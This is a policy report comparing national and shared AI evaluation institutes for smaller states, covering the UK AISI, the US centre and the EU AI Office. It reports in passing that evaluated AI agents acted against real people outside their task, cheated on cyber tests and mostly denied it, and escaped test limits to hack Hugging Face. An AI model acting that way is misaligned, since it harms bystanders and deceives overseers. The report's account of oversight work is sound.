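# National AI Evaluation Institutes or Shared Ones: The Choice for Smaller States

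## What an evaluation institute does and how states can provide one

An AI evaluation institute is a public body that tests frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Its staff run structured tests, called evaluations, to find out what a model can do, how it behaves and how well its safeguards hold. Many of these institutes are called AI safety institutes or AI security institutes. Governments fund them so that they don't have to take a developer's word on how dangerous its own product is. A state without a leading developer has to decide whether to set up its own institute, share one with other states or rely on what others publish.

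The institutes date from November 2023, when the British government held a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. Before then, according to *The Importance of AI Safety Institutes* (Mohanty and Bharadwaj, 2024), companies only briefed officials on the risks of their models. At the summit, the companies present committed to independent testing. *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), a paper from the think tank CSIS, lists the institutes in order: Britain's and the United States' at the summit, then those of Japan, Singapore and the European Union in early 2024, with Canada and South Korea announcing plans later. By 2026 CEPA, another think tank, also listed Germany, Brazil, Israel and China.

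These bodies differ in structure and legal powers. Singapore gave the job to an existing university centre. The EU gave it to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models for all EU members. Unlike the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the AI Office has legal powers over developers.

The American body began as the US AI Safety Institute, inside the federal standards agency NIST, and has been renamed twice. In June 2025, according to NIST, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), "super intelligence" being President Trump's preferred term for AI. The latest change is recent, as a NIST report last updated on 12 August still uses the old name, while Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials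 to move to White House* (2026), dated 12 October, uses the new one. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the centre's remit is to make voluntary agreements with developers and to lead unclassified evaluations of risks to national security, chiefly in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons.

### One evaluation from start to finish

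In November 2026 AISI tested whether GPT-6.2 Astra, then OpenAI's unreleased flagship, could break into a well-defended company network. Most of the steps are public, so the case is a good example of what an evaluation institute does.

The first step is to choose a risk. AISI had been measuring hacking ability for some time, and its tests were becoming too easy. The simplest are capture-the-flag puzzles, which each test a single skill, whereas a real attack chains dozens of steps across many machines. So AISI had built "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts. By July several publicly released models had also finished it. Once the leading models can pass a test, it is of little use for measuring how much further they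 could go.

Next the institute builds the tasks. The replacement was Zero Energy, a harder cyber range (a simulated network for practising attacks). It took five months to design, build and secure, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). AISI made it with a security firm, SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. Unlike earlier ranges, it contained no weak path for the model to find. An institute does not have to make every test itself. In October 2026 the company Scale published DualChem, a test of chemistry risks, through a partnership with the US centre, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026).

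The institute then needs access to the model. AISI cannot compel developers to provide it, so it relies on agreements. CEPA says AISI has agreements with OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The American centre works the same way; CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026) covers its agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. For the Zero Energy test, AISI worked from 10 to 13 November on a pre-release version of Astra with its cyber safeguards switched off.

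Testers connect the model to software tools so that it can issue commands, read the output and work for hours without help. In August AISI reported that agents in one of its cyber evaluations had acted against real people, well outside their task. The institute had given them internet access because a real attacker would have it. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how the institute paused its riskiest cyber tests, then tightened control of internet access, introduced live monitoring and rethought how staff design the tests. Most work resumed around the start of October. A new institute that wanted to run such tests would need the same precautions from its first day.

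Scoring looks easy on the Zero Energy range, which Astra solved in all 12 runs, at a median of 15.4 hours and $168 in model usage. The previous model, GPT-6 Astra, solved it in all 11 runs that finished, but needed a median of 42.6 hours and $429. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

Still, a raw score can mislead. Models often reach the answer by a route that their testers never meant to allow. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI checked five frontier models for cheating on cyber tasks and caught all five, most of which would not admit it when asked. Somebody therefore has to check how the model got its answer. The test itself may also be flawed. *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (Thesis9, 2026) points out that a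 setup error gave Astra a head start and that no security team was watching the network. Especially beside the older model's zero, twelve out of twelve is strong evidence of a jump in ability, but it is weaker evidence about what would happen at a real company with staff on duty.

The last step is to report the findings. A developer can use them to repair its model or to check its own risk rating. AISI said its results supported OpenAI's judgement that both Astra models had reached the company's "Critical" threshold for cyber capability. A government can use the findings to warn people, as the NCSC did in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). AISI published its account, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), on 1 December, 18 days after testing ended and about two weeks after OpenAI put the model on sale.

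### Levels of access

What testers can learn depends a great deal on what the developer lets them use.

Through the public interface, testers use the model as any customer does. They can see how the product behaves and whether its safeguards block a harmful request, but if the model refuses, they do not know whether it was capable of the task. They also depend on the company's servers. In July 2026, British and American testers examined Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, before Moonshot was due to release the weights. They ran only some of their tests because of the way Moonshot hosted the model, according to NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Their overall estimate of its hacking ability rested on a single set of 41 tasks and had a wider margin of error than for other models.

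Pre-release access means permission to test a model before its developer offers it to customers. Its main advantage is that the developer can fix weaknesses before the public uses the model. Before OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, AISI found more than a dozen weaknesses that could have let users develop biological weapons, and CEPA reports that OpenAI fixed them all before the launch. The drawbacks are that the developer sets the timetable and that the model may still change between testing and release.

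Testing a version with safeguards removed shows what the model could do if nothing held it back. This is useful because safeguards fail, and because somebody may later release an equally able model without any. But the result doesn't show how well the product on sale resists misuse, so a tester would ideally want both versions. In the Kimi K3 comparison, the American models ran with their safeguards off, while Kimi K3 kept its own. On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, against 28.5 for the best American models. The comparison seems fair enough in this case, since Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

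Internal documents contain information that testers cannot get by questioning the model. They might include records of how the company trained the model, the company's own test results, incident reports and plans for protecting the model from theft. A tester can use these to judge whether the developer looked hard enough for dangers, or whether the test questions were already in the model's training data.

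The weights are the numbers, set during training, that make up the model. A tester that has them can run the model on its own machines for as long as it likes, without showing the developer its tests. It can also retrain the model to remove the safeguards, or study the model's inner workings. Companies closely guard the weights of their best closed models, but anyone may download the weights of an open-weight model without asking.

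By testing open models, a small state with no agreement with any developer can see roughly where the closed frontier stood half a year earlier, at least on cyber. AISI found that two leading open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were about as good at hacking as closed models released four to seven months before them. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. Capabilities can change a lot in half a year. Mythos Preview scored 3 out of 10 on a weakly defended network, and seven months later Astra scored 12 out of 12 on a hardened one.

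### Five arrangements

States can arrange all this in five main ways, ordered by how much of the work each state does itself.

1. A full national institute covers several risks and carries out every step with its own staff, under its own agreements with developers. AISI is the standard example.
2. A small specialised national institute does the same for one or two subjects that it knows well, and takes the rest from others.
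3. A shared institute is one body that tests on behalf of several states. The AI Office, which serves 27, is the nearest thing in existence.
4. In joint testing, separate institutes run agreed tests on the same models and compare results, as the British and Americans did with Kimi K3.
5. A state that relies on published results tests nothing. It needs only a few officials who can read a technical report and tell what follows from it.

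A state can combine these. Germany, for instance, has its own institute and also comes under the AI Office.

The fifth option is by far the cheapest and often good enough. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, for example, gives any government the patterns from two years of tests for free. Its weakness is that the publisher can stop. According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), the American centre has stopped publishing its research, and Congress began asking in August why its reports on how safely AI systems performed had suddenly stopped. The centre has no permanent leader, and its officials have recently had to report informally to the White House. On 24 November it did publish draft guidance, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), on measuring how much a model adds to what people could do without it, but guidance on testing is not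 much use to a country that was counting on the results.

Pooling here means any sharing between states. An evaluation involves staff, computing power, tests, access and results, and states can pool any one of these while keeping the others to themselves.

Tests are probably the easiest to share. AISI gives away Inspect, its software for running evaluations, and other governments already use it. The tasks are a little harder to share, since a task that everyone can read may end up in a model's training data. Governments can share results in a public report or in a confidential note to another government. One country might also lend a chemist to another's institute for a month, without a common budget or a treaty.

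Sharing computing power can mean that several institutes use one data centre, each running an open-weight model on its own private tests. How much this saves depends on the test. At the median price, Astra's 12 runs on Zero Energy would have cost about $2,000 in model usage, surely far less than the five months of expert work that went into the range. For tests like this, two states would save more by sharing the range than by sharing the computers.

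Access is difficult to share because the developer controls it. Permission for one institute to test an unreleased model does not automatically extend to that institute's partners. States that want to share access therefore need the developer's agreement, unless the model's weights are open.

On 21 May 2024, at a second summit, in Seoul, ten countries and the EU adopted the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024). The ten were Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. They declared a "shared intent to take steps" towards a common scientific understanding of AI safety and compatible testing methods. Those steps "may include" sharing information about models, exchanging or jointly creating evaluations and data sets, and setting up shared technical resources.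 They also stated an ambition to develop an international network, and the members of the resulting network now test models jointly.

The statement is loosely worded throughout. The signatories promised no money, set no deadlines and wrote nothing about access to unreleased models. CSIS favours cooperation because it keeps institutes from duplicating one another's research, but noted before the network's first meeting that the statement defined no specific goals or mechanisms. It also warned that cooperation takes staff time and possibly money, both of which are scarcer at a small institute.

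## The British institute: what a large national body costs and produces

AISI is the yardstick for a full national institute because it has the largest government technical team in the world working on AI safety and security. It puts its funding at £66 million per financial year. The accounts of its parent department, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, give a similar figure of £240 million for 2026–27 to 2029–30, or an average of £60 million a year, from the department's research budget (DSIT, 2026). In October 2026 the government promised another £120 million (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI*, 2026). Koopman (2026), in *Budget 2026*, counted more than £700 million for AI safety and British technology firms in the same Budget. If AISI spends the £120 million over the same four years, its budget will average £90 million a year.

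The institute has about 200 staff, according to *Director AISI*, a job advert the AI Security Institute published in June 2026. Just over half are technical. The others work on policy, operations, delivery and national security, because the institute has to deal with developers and brief ministers as well as test software. Its £66 million budget comes to £330,000 per employee, about twice the top of the director's pay scale, so a good part of it must go on things other than salaries, including grants. AISI's Alignment Project, which funds outside research on making AI systems behave as intended, has awarded over £27 million to more than 60 teams.

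AISI's yearly budget of £66 million almost certainly leaves out the supercomputers it uses. It has priority access to more than £1.5 billion worth of public computing, over 20 times that budget, though Britain also provides these machines for other research. A state without such machines could still test closed models, since these run on the developer's servers and the tester pays only for usage. It would have more trouble with the largest open-weight models, which a tester has to host somewhere.

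### Hiring people who could earn more elsewhere

The advert offered the director between £100,000 and £162,500, plus a pension contribution of almost 29%. This is generous by government standards, since the department would pay at most £174,000 to the official in charge of all its work on AI, quantum computing and semiconductors, according to Civil Service World's *DSIT offers £174k for AI and emerging tech DG*. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, acknowledge that the private sector pays more, but credit AISI with bringing top technical people into government anyway. Jade Leung, its chief technology officer until September 2026, had led the governance team at OpenAI. Its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, and research director, Chris Summerfield, had between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford.

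Hiring speed was an obstacle as well as pay. AI specialists expect to go from application to first day in about a week, but the British civil service normally has to fill jobs by open competition. In 2024 AISI took the problem to the Civil Service Commission, which enforces this rule. The Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) describes the solution. The law already allowed exceptions where the civil service needs them, so the Commission tried out "class approvals", in which it approved a type of role and a way of hiring in advance and AISI could then make a small number of appointments within those limits. In return AISI put candidates through several technical and behavioural interviews and reported regularly on whom it had hired. The Commission publishes the more senior appointments. It later raised the number of exceptions allowed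 and offered the same arrangement to other organisations.

Some of these jobs are temporary. The Civil Service Commission's *Class Bulk Appointees April September 2025* (2025) lists a head of testing approved for 24 months. A fixed term probably suits a researcher who wants to spend time in government without giving up a career in industry. But the institute has to keep recruiting, and people may go on to work for companies whose models they tested. British MPs already worry about similar conflicts elsewhere. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee, objected in a letter to the AI minister, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), that the chair of ARIA, a public research funder, was keeping that post while taking a senior job at Anthropic.

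Fast hiring made it possible for people to join, but they probably wanted to largely because of the two things the advert stresses, direct access to advanced models and the authority of the state. Very few employers other than the AI companies can let a researcher test an unreleased model with its safeguards off. If that access is a large part of why people join, an institute without it would find hiring harder, even with the same rules and salaries.

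### What the institute produces

AISI had tested more than 30 advanced models by the end of March 2026, according to DSIT, or roughly one a month since it opened. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that its pre-release tests have found dozens of vulnerabilities. The number of models is hard to judge by itself because one test may take an afternoon and another months of preparation. The vulnerabilities are better evidence of value, since each one gives a developer something to fix.

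AISI also tracks how fast the models improve. In November 2025 it estimated that their cyber abilities were doubling every eight months, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. By February 2026 it had lowered the estimate to 4.7 months. The next two leading models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, then exceeded that trend by a wide margin.

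The evaluation of Mythos Preview is a good example of the work of the AI Security Institute (AISI). Anthropic announced the model on 7 April 2026, and AISI had published its results by 14 April, when the programmer Simon Willison discussed them in *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now* (2026). AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes a two-part design.

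One was a set of capture-the-flag puzzles at four levels, from tasks for a technical person with no security training to tasks for experts. The model attempted them in five runs. On the harder puzzles, each run could use up to 50 million tokens, the small units of text that a model reads and writes and that developers charge for. Mythos Preview solved 73% of the expert tasks. No model had solved any of these before April 2025.

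The other part used simulated networks. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish The Last Ones, a 32-step attack, and averaged 22 steps over ten attempts. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos Preview failed on a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates the control systems of an industrial site. AISI interpreted this failure cautiously because the model got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so the test did not measure its ability to attack the industrial part.

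AISI was just as careful about the success. Neither range had anyone defending it, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms, so AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it had a way in. That was a fair reading, but Shah (2026) reports in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that in May AISI tested a newer version of the same model, which finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. A government that paid for a single evaluation in April would have had outdated results for Cooling Tower about a month later, which is a strong argument for employing permanent staff rather than commissioning occasional evaluations.

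The test budget also affects the result. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens for each attempt on a range, and Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the limit. In July AISI warned more generally, as MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) summarises, that developers and policymakers should read any estimate of cyber risk together with the computing budget behind it, and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive." Too small a budget makes the estimate too low, not just less precise, so a small institute would tell its government that a model is safer than it is. The runs on Zero Energy were cheap, but an institute has to pay for several attempts at each of many tasks, and for testing a new leading model every few weeks.

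### What a smaller state could copy

The hiring arrangement is probably the easiest part to copy. It needs a cooperative regulator and an exception in the law, and costs almost nothing.

Political backing also costs little money, though a government can't decree that it will last. AISI has been close to the prime minister's office throughout. Leung was the Prime Minister's adviser on AI while also running AISI's technology, until she stepped back from both jobs and became the institute's vice-chair, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). An earlier director, Ollie Ilott, had been deputy principal private secretary to the prime minister. At the end of November the current directors wrote directly to the prime minister about their concerns in de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security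 Institute*. AISI said that month that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that nobody has reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). Such access may be easier to arrange in a small state, where fewer officials stand between a technical team and the head of government.

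An institute's ties with security agencies depend on which agencies the state already has. One of AISI's interim directors, Adam Beaumont, had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency. AISI can also call on the NCSC, whose staff know how real attacks unfold. A country with a good cyber agency could similarly lend its institute a few people. An institute in a country without one would have to learn from published reports and private firms.

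London's pool of workers is much harder to reproduce. Google DeepMind has its headquarters there, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri describe a British industry of testing firms and think tanks that employs 12,500 people and is worth more than £1 billion a year. They also say this industry grew up around AISI and the Bletchley summit, so a new institute might attract some of its own workforce over time. It could also recruit abroad. AISI says in its job adverts that some roles may be open to applicants of any nationality.

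AISI was the first state body of its kind, so when it opened, a developer that wanted to show goodwill towards governments had one obvious place to go. Cavanaugh and Camilleri count similar organisations in ten other countries. The next institute to seek early access will be approaching companies that already have testers, and it will need to offer something those testers lack, perhaps knowledge of a language or a particular industry.

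### Inspect, and what it saves a newcomer

States that start later have one clear advantage, because AISI has already paid for much of the software. It released Inspect, the program behind many of its evaluations, in May 2024 for anyone to use and change. In the announcement, *AI Safety Institute releases new AI safety evaluations platform*, AISI's chair, Ian Hogarth, said he hoped Inspect would become a building block for other institutes.

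The AI Security Institute's *Inspect* documentation describes the standard parts of an evaluation: a dataset of tasks, a solver that sets how the model works on each task, and a scorer that marks the result. The solver might have the model answer once or use tools over many turns, and the scorer sometimes uses a second model to grade the result. Inspect also logs each run so that a colleague can check how the model reached its answer. Since the parts are separate, a tester can swap in a new model without rewriting the test, and two institutes that use the same settings can compare their scores.

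A companion library, Inspect Evals, contains more than 200 ready-made tests of coding, reasoning, knowledge and behaviour. AISI started it because testers struggled with practical problems such as the lack of shared measurement standards.

Many testers have adopted Inspect. The AI Security Institute's *Releasing AISI’s Engineering Playbook* names METR, an American non-profit that has built its own testing platform on Inspect, and mentions other governments without naming them. According to Cavanaugh and Camilleri, the users include several national institutes. The British firm Apollo Research gave up its own system after a three-month trial, because Inspect had features that would have taken it months to build. Apollo Research's *Apollo is adopting Inspect* lists less control over major design decisions among the drawbacks. A small state would also have less control, but the code is open,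 so it could keep and alter its copy even if Britain stopped maintaining the original.

The playbook describes the infrastructure that AISI spent two years building to support its tests. It explains how to run untrusted code in isolation, with stricter containment for riskier work, and how to log and budget calls to developers' models. It also covers the workspace researchers need and how to host very large open-weight models on a supercomputer. AISI links to the code where it can, and wrote the guide partly for organisations "building their own AISI".

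With this free software and its ready-made tests, a handful of engineers with ordinary customer accounts could probably be running established tests within weeks, though they could do far less than AISI can. Anyone can read the ready-made tests, including the companies that train the models, and private tests like Zero Energy require specialists and months of work. The software also doesn't provide biologists, security clearances or agreements with developers. It therefore reduces the cost of starting an institute much more than the cost of running a very good one.

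### Access without legal power

Despite its money and connections, AISI cannot compel a developer to share a model, and Parliament would have to pass a law to give it that power. In her September letter, Onwurah asked whether voluntary commitments were still enough after OpenAI agents had escaped the limits of a test in July and hacked the model-hosting platform Hugging Face. A month later, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, promised in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026) to "legislate wherever necessary", but he did not commit to a power to compel access to models.

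Cavanaugh and Camilleri argued in November 2026 that AISI should rely less on testing before release. Their main evidence is that its access lapsed for 17 days that autumn after the White House asked developers to hold back new models. They also point to growing competition from other public bodies and American non-profits. They want AISI to do more to build up Britain's private testing industry by making Inspect the common standard and helping to set requirements for firms that test AI used in critical infrastructure. The UK's accreditation service could then certify the firms that meet them. They also want AISI to take on neglected research, such as how to verify what AI developers are doing and how to trace the actions of AI agents. They think other countries might accept Britain as an honest broker because it is not one of the two AI superpowers.

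Cavanaugh and Camilleri are right that a whole institute shouldn't rest on early access that a foreign government can interrupt. But this access still gives Britain information that it can't easily get another way. A body limited to the public version of GPT-6.2 Astra, for example, would have struggled to learn as much about the model's hacking ability as AISI did. Early access also probably helps AISI hire the people who would do the other work. Cavanaugh and Camilleri themselves warn against overstretching the technical staff, and their plan to support a private industry would need a political decision to widen AISI's remit.

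For Britain, their proposal makes most sense as insurance, while early testing continues for as long as companies allow it. The proposal fits a smaller state better, because a new institute there may never get early access. It could still set testing requirements for the country's hospitals and power grid, or study how to trace AI agents, without a developer's permission.

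## The EU AI Office: one evaluator for 27 states

AISI can test an unreleased model only if the developer agrees, but the AI Office can demand access on behalf of all 27 EU members, and the European Commission can fine a developer that refuses. This arrangement is the strongest existing form of pooling, because the members share legal power as well as staff and money.

The Office, set up in 2024, is mainly a regulator responsible for enforcing the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI. It needs a legal ground for each test, whereas AISI can test a model simply to find out what it can do.

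The Act's heaviest duties fall on developers of the most advanced general-purpose models, which may pose "systemic risks", meaning risks of large-scale harm. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists biological and nuclear incidents, cyber attacks, manipulation and loss of control among these risks. Since 2 August 2025 these developers have had to notify the Commission when they know they are building such a model, and to assess and reduce its risks, according to the Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. Most of them have signed a Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to meeting these duties. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories and Meta as the most prominent developer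 that has not signed. The Office could only ask developers to cooperate until 2 August 2026, when it gained the power to compel them.

### From a request to a recall

The Office's powers come in three steps, starting with a request for information. Under *Article 91* of the AI Act, the Commission may ask a developer for the technical documents the Act already requires it to write, and for anything else the Commission needs to check compliance. The request must state its legal basis, its purpose, a deadline and the fines for a false or incomplete answer. The Office may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer. Through these requests, the Office can obtain a developer's own test results and safety procedures.

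The second step is an evaluation, which *Article 92* allows on two grounds. The Office may evaluate a model to check whether the developer is complying, if the documents have not settled the question, or to investigate a systemic risk, especially after an alert from the Scientific Panel, a group of independent experts. In both cases it must first consult the AI Board, where each member state has a representative. The European Commission can appoint outside experts to do the testing and can demand access to the model, including its source code.

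The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (July 2026) sets out what access to a model includes. The Commission can ask for the weights, the infrastructure that hosts the model and every level of access that the developer's own employees have. It can set a minimum speed and throughput, which should prevent hosting problems like those British and American testers had with Kimi K3. It can also make the developer switch off any logging that would record what the testers do, so the developer can't collect the Office's private test questions and train its next model on them.

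On paper, this is as much access as any tester could want. But the Office has to establish a ground, consult the Board and set a deadline before it can start, so its procedure is better suited to a long study of a model that has already caused concern than to measuring every new model as it appears. By comparison, AISI finished its tests of GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy in four days, before the model went on sale.

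The third step is to make the developer change something. Under *Article 93*, the Commission may request that a developer comply with its duties, or reduce a risk if an evaluation has raised serious concern about it. It may also request that the developer restrict the model's sale, withdraw it or recall it. Christoph notes that a company can instead offer commitments, which the Commission can make legally binding before it closes the case, much as it does in competition law. In urgent cases, the July regulation lets the Commission act before it opens formal proceedings, even to keep a model off the market, if there is a risk of serious damage and the developer appears to have broken the law.

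Fines back up all three steps. The ceiling in the European Commission's *Article 101* is 3% of a company's worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, Christoph puts 3% at more than €9 billion. Christoph wrongly gives a lower ceiling of 1% for companies that withhold information or access. *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models* puts those refusals under the same 3% ceiling as every other breach. The difference matters because a developer with something serious to hide might willingly pay a small fine to keep testers out.

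A small state could copy these articles into its own law, but they would probably do little good there. A developer might leave a market of five million people rather than hand over its weights, but leaving the whole EU would cost it far more. A single enforcer also helps. Christoph notes that enforcement of the EU's data protection law by 27 national authorities has been slow and uneven, and that some of those authorities lack resources.

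### About 40 people

The unit that would use these powers is small. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) put the unit's staff at 36 in late July 2026. According to *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* (Pisonero Hernández), Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, had told the European Parliament in June that the Office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, most of whom had technical backgrounds.

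Both counts almost certainly describe the same unit. The gap of a few people could come from departures, or from only one count including temporary staff. The figure of 140 covers the whole Office, which also deals with banned uses of AI, labelling rules and support for European AI companies. The right comparison with AISI is therefore about 40 people against just over 100 technical staff in London. The Office's 40 also have a law to enforce, which AISI's staff do not, and must read companies' documents, negotiate with them and build cases that would survive in court.

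Amendments to the Act in 2026, known as the Digital Omnibus, also expanded the Office's work. They gave it sole charge of AI systems whose provider also made the underlying model, which would include ChatGPT, and of those built into very large online platforms.

Hiring has been slow from the start. In autumn 2025, Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* attributed this mostly to the Commission's rules. Advertised salaries ran from about $55,000 to $120,000, with very little tax. That is good pay for most of Europe but far below what AI companies offer, and rigid pay scales left little room to offer a particular candidate more. Applications took several months, and some candidates accepted other jobs in the meantime. Staff must be EU citizens and live in Brussels, but many European specialists prefer London, Paris or the United States. There is also political pressure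 to balance nationalities, though apparently no formal quota. At least two of the Office's staff left for AISI in 2025.

AISI faced some of the same problems and solved them by getting an exception to the civil service rules and opening some posts to any nationality. The Office can't easily do either, since its employment rules cover all the EU institutions. A new shared institute with its own rules could avoid this constraint, but any body that answers to many governments is likely to face pressure over the nationality of its staff.

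This has slowed hiring. In autumn 2025 the Office had just over 125 staff and planned to recruit 35 more by the end of the year. By the following June it had just over 140, less than half the planned increase. The post of lead scientific adviser, who helps direct the testing of models, took even longer to fill. Applications closed in December 2024, but the Commission did not announce the appointment of Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, until enforcement began in August 2026.

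If the EU's budget allows, the Commission expects to offer about 40 contract posts over 2027, according to its *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026). Contracts start at one year and can run to six. The posts are for lawyers, paralegals and operations staff as well as technologists, and most will go to the AI safety unit and the regulation and compliance unit. Even if every post went to AI safety, that unit would have about 80 people. Pour Demain, a think tank that Christoph cites, recommends at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, argued in December 2024 that the compliance and safety units needed at least 200 between them.

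These targets may sound like the usual pleas for a bigger budget, but the comparison with AISI suggests that they are about right.

### Buying in expertise

Since the Office can't hire enough specialists, it pays outside organisations to do part of the work. In spring 2025 it announced a tender worth €9.08 million, which the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* describes. The tender has six lots, and five of them cover one risk each:

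- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats
- cyber offence
- loss of control
- harmful manipulation
- sociotechnical risks, which arise from the way people and institutions use AI

For these risks, the contractors are to run workshops on how the harm could occur, build evaluation tools, write a standard procedure and reporting template, and keep monitoring the risk. The sixth lot pays for software and infrastructure to test AI agents on many benchmarks.

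The whole tender is worth roughly an eighth of AISI's yearly budget and averages about €1.5 million per lot. That is enough to buy good tests, but a test can go out of date within months, as The Last Ones did. The Office will have to keep buying tests, and it needs its own staff who can tell when a contractor's test has become too easy. The monitoring in the contracts should help with that.

The Scientific Panel is another source of expertise. The Commission appointed its 60 members for two years in June 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). Most work in academia, according to the Commission's *AI scientific panel*. Members can alert the Office to a systemic risk or ask the Commission to demand information from a developer, and the Commission can appoint any of them as an evaluator without a competition. The panel held a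 special meeting on 9 October about models that had escaped their developers' control. It first met in person on 23 November, according to the Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*.

The Office also depends on outside evaluators. Under the Code of Practice, developers are expected to bring them in, and the Office has to decide how far to trust the evaluators' reports. On 15 July 2026 it presented a scoring system to experts from 19 organisations. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, an October report on that workshop, describes two sets of criteria. Evaluators should know both the risk and how to test for it, and the developer should have no managerial, financial or operational influence over them. The Office says its views may still change.

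When the Commission appoints evaluators itself, the July regulation requires it to review any contracts they have had with AI developers over at least the previous 12 months. It must also check that they can protect confidential information, and the developer may object to a particular expert. But testing firms gain most of their experience by working for developers, and Christoph describes the pool of independent evaluators qualified to assess frontier models as even smaller than the Office's staff. The regulation doesn't ban evaluators with recent contracts, which is sensible because a strict ban would probably exclude many of the best. Even a well-funded shared body could still run short of evaluators.

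### What a member state receives

A member state with no institute of its own benefits from enforcement without having to ask. If the Commission makes a developer fix or withdraw a model, that protects people in Malta as much as people in Germany.

Member states get much less information. Their representatives on the AI Board hear about an evaluation before it starts, because the Office has to consult them. But Article 92 doesn't oblige the Office to send governments the results. It may well brief the Board anyway, as far as it can without revealing business secrets.

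*Article 75, EU AI Act* gives national authorities their clearest right to information. An authority investigating a "high-risk" AI system, such as software that ranks job applicants, may need information about the general-purpose model the system runs on. If it can't get that information, it can send the Office a reasoned request. Under the original 2024 wording, the Office has 30 days to supply whatever it considers relevant to the case, and the authority must keep this confidential.

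This right is narrow. It helps an authority judge one product, and the Office decides what is relevant. It will also be of little use until the rules for high-risk systems apply, which the Digital Omnibus postponed to December 2027, and to August 2028 for systems inside regulated products such as machinery. A health minister could not use Article 75 to find out whether this month's new model could help someone attack the country's hospitals. The minister could ask the Office informally, or turn to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, which Anthropic had offered access to Mythos by June. But national security lies outside the Act, and neither body has to run a test to answer such a question.

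Member states can also draw on the Office's experts. The Scientific Panel advises national authorities as well as the Office, as does the Advisory Forum, which the Commission appointed in June. The technologists the Office hires in 2027 may work on joint investigations with member states, which would be a good way for a small country's officials to learn how to do this work. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) is for firms that build products on another developer's model and believe that developer has broken the rules. A small software company in Portugal could use it without its government's help.

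In return, each member state has to keep competent staff of its own. National authorities enforce the Act for most AI systems, and the Commission has said that this will work only if governments give them adequate resources. Those resources were already in doubt in 2025, when Kai Zenner, a digital policy adviser in the European Parliament, said that "most member states are almost broke" and were losing their experts to technology companies. The shared Office does the hardest testing for small states, but each still needs a few people who know what to ask the Office and can understand its answers.

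### The first four months of enforcement

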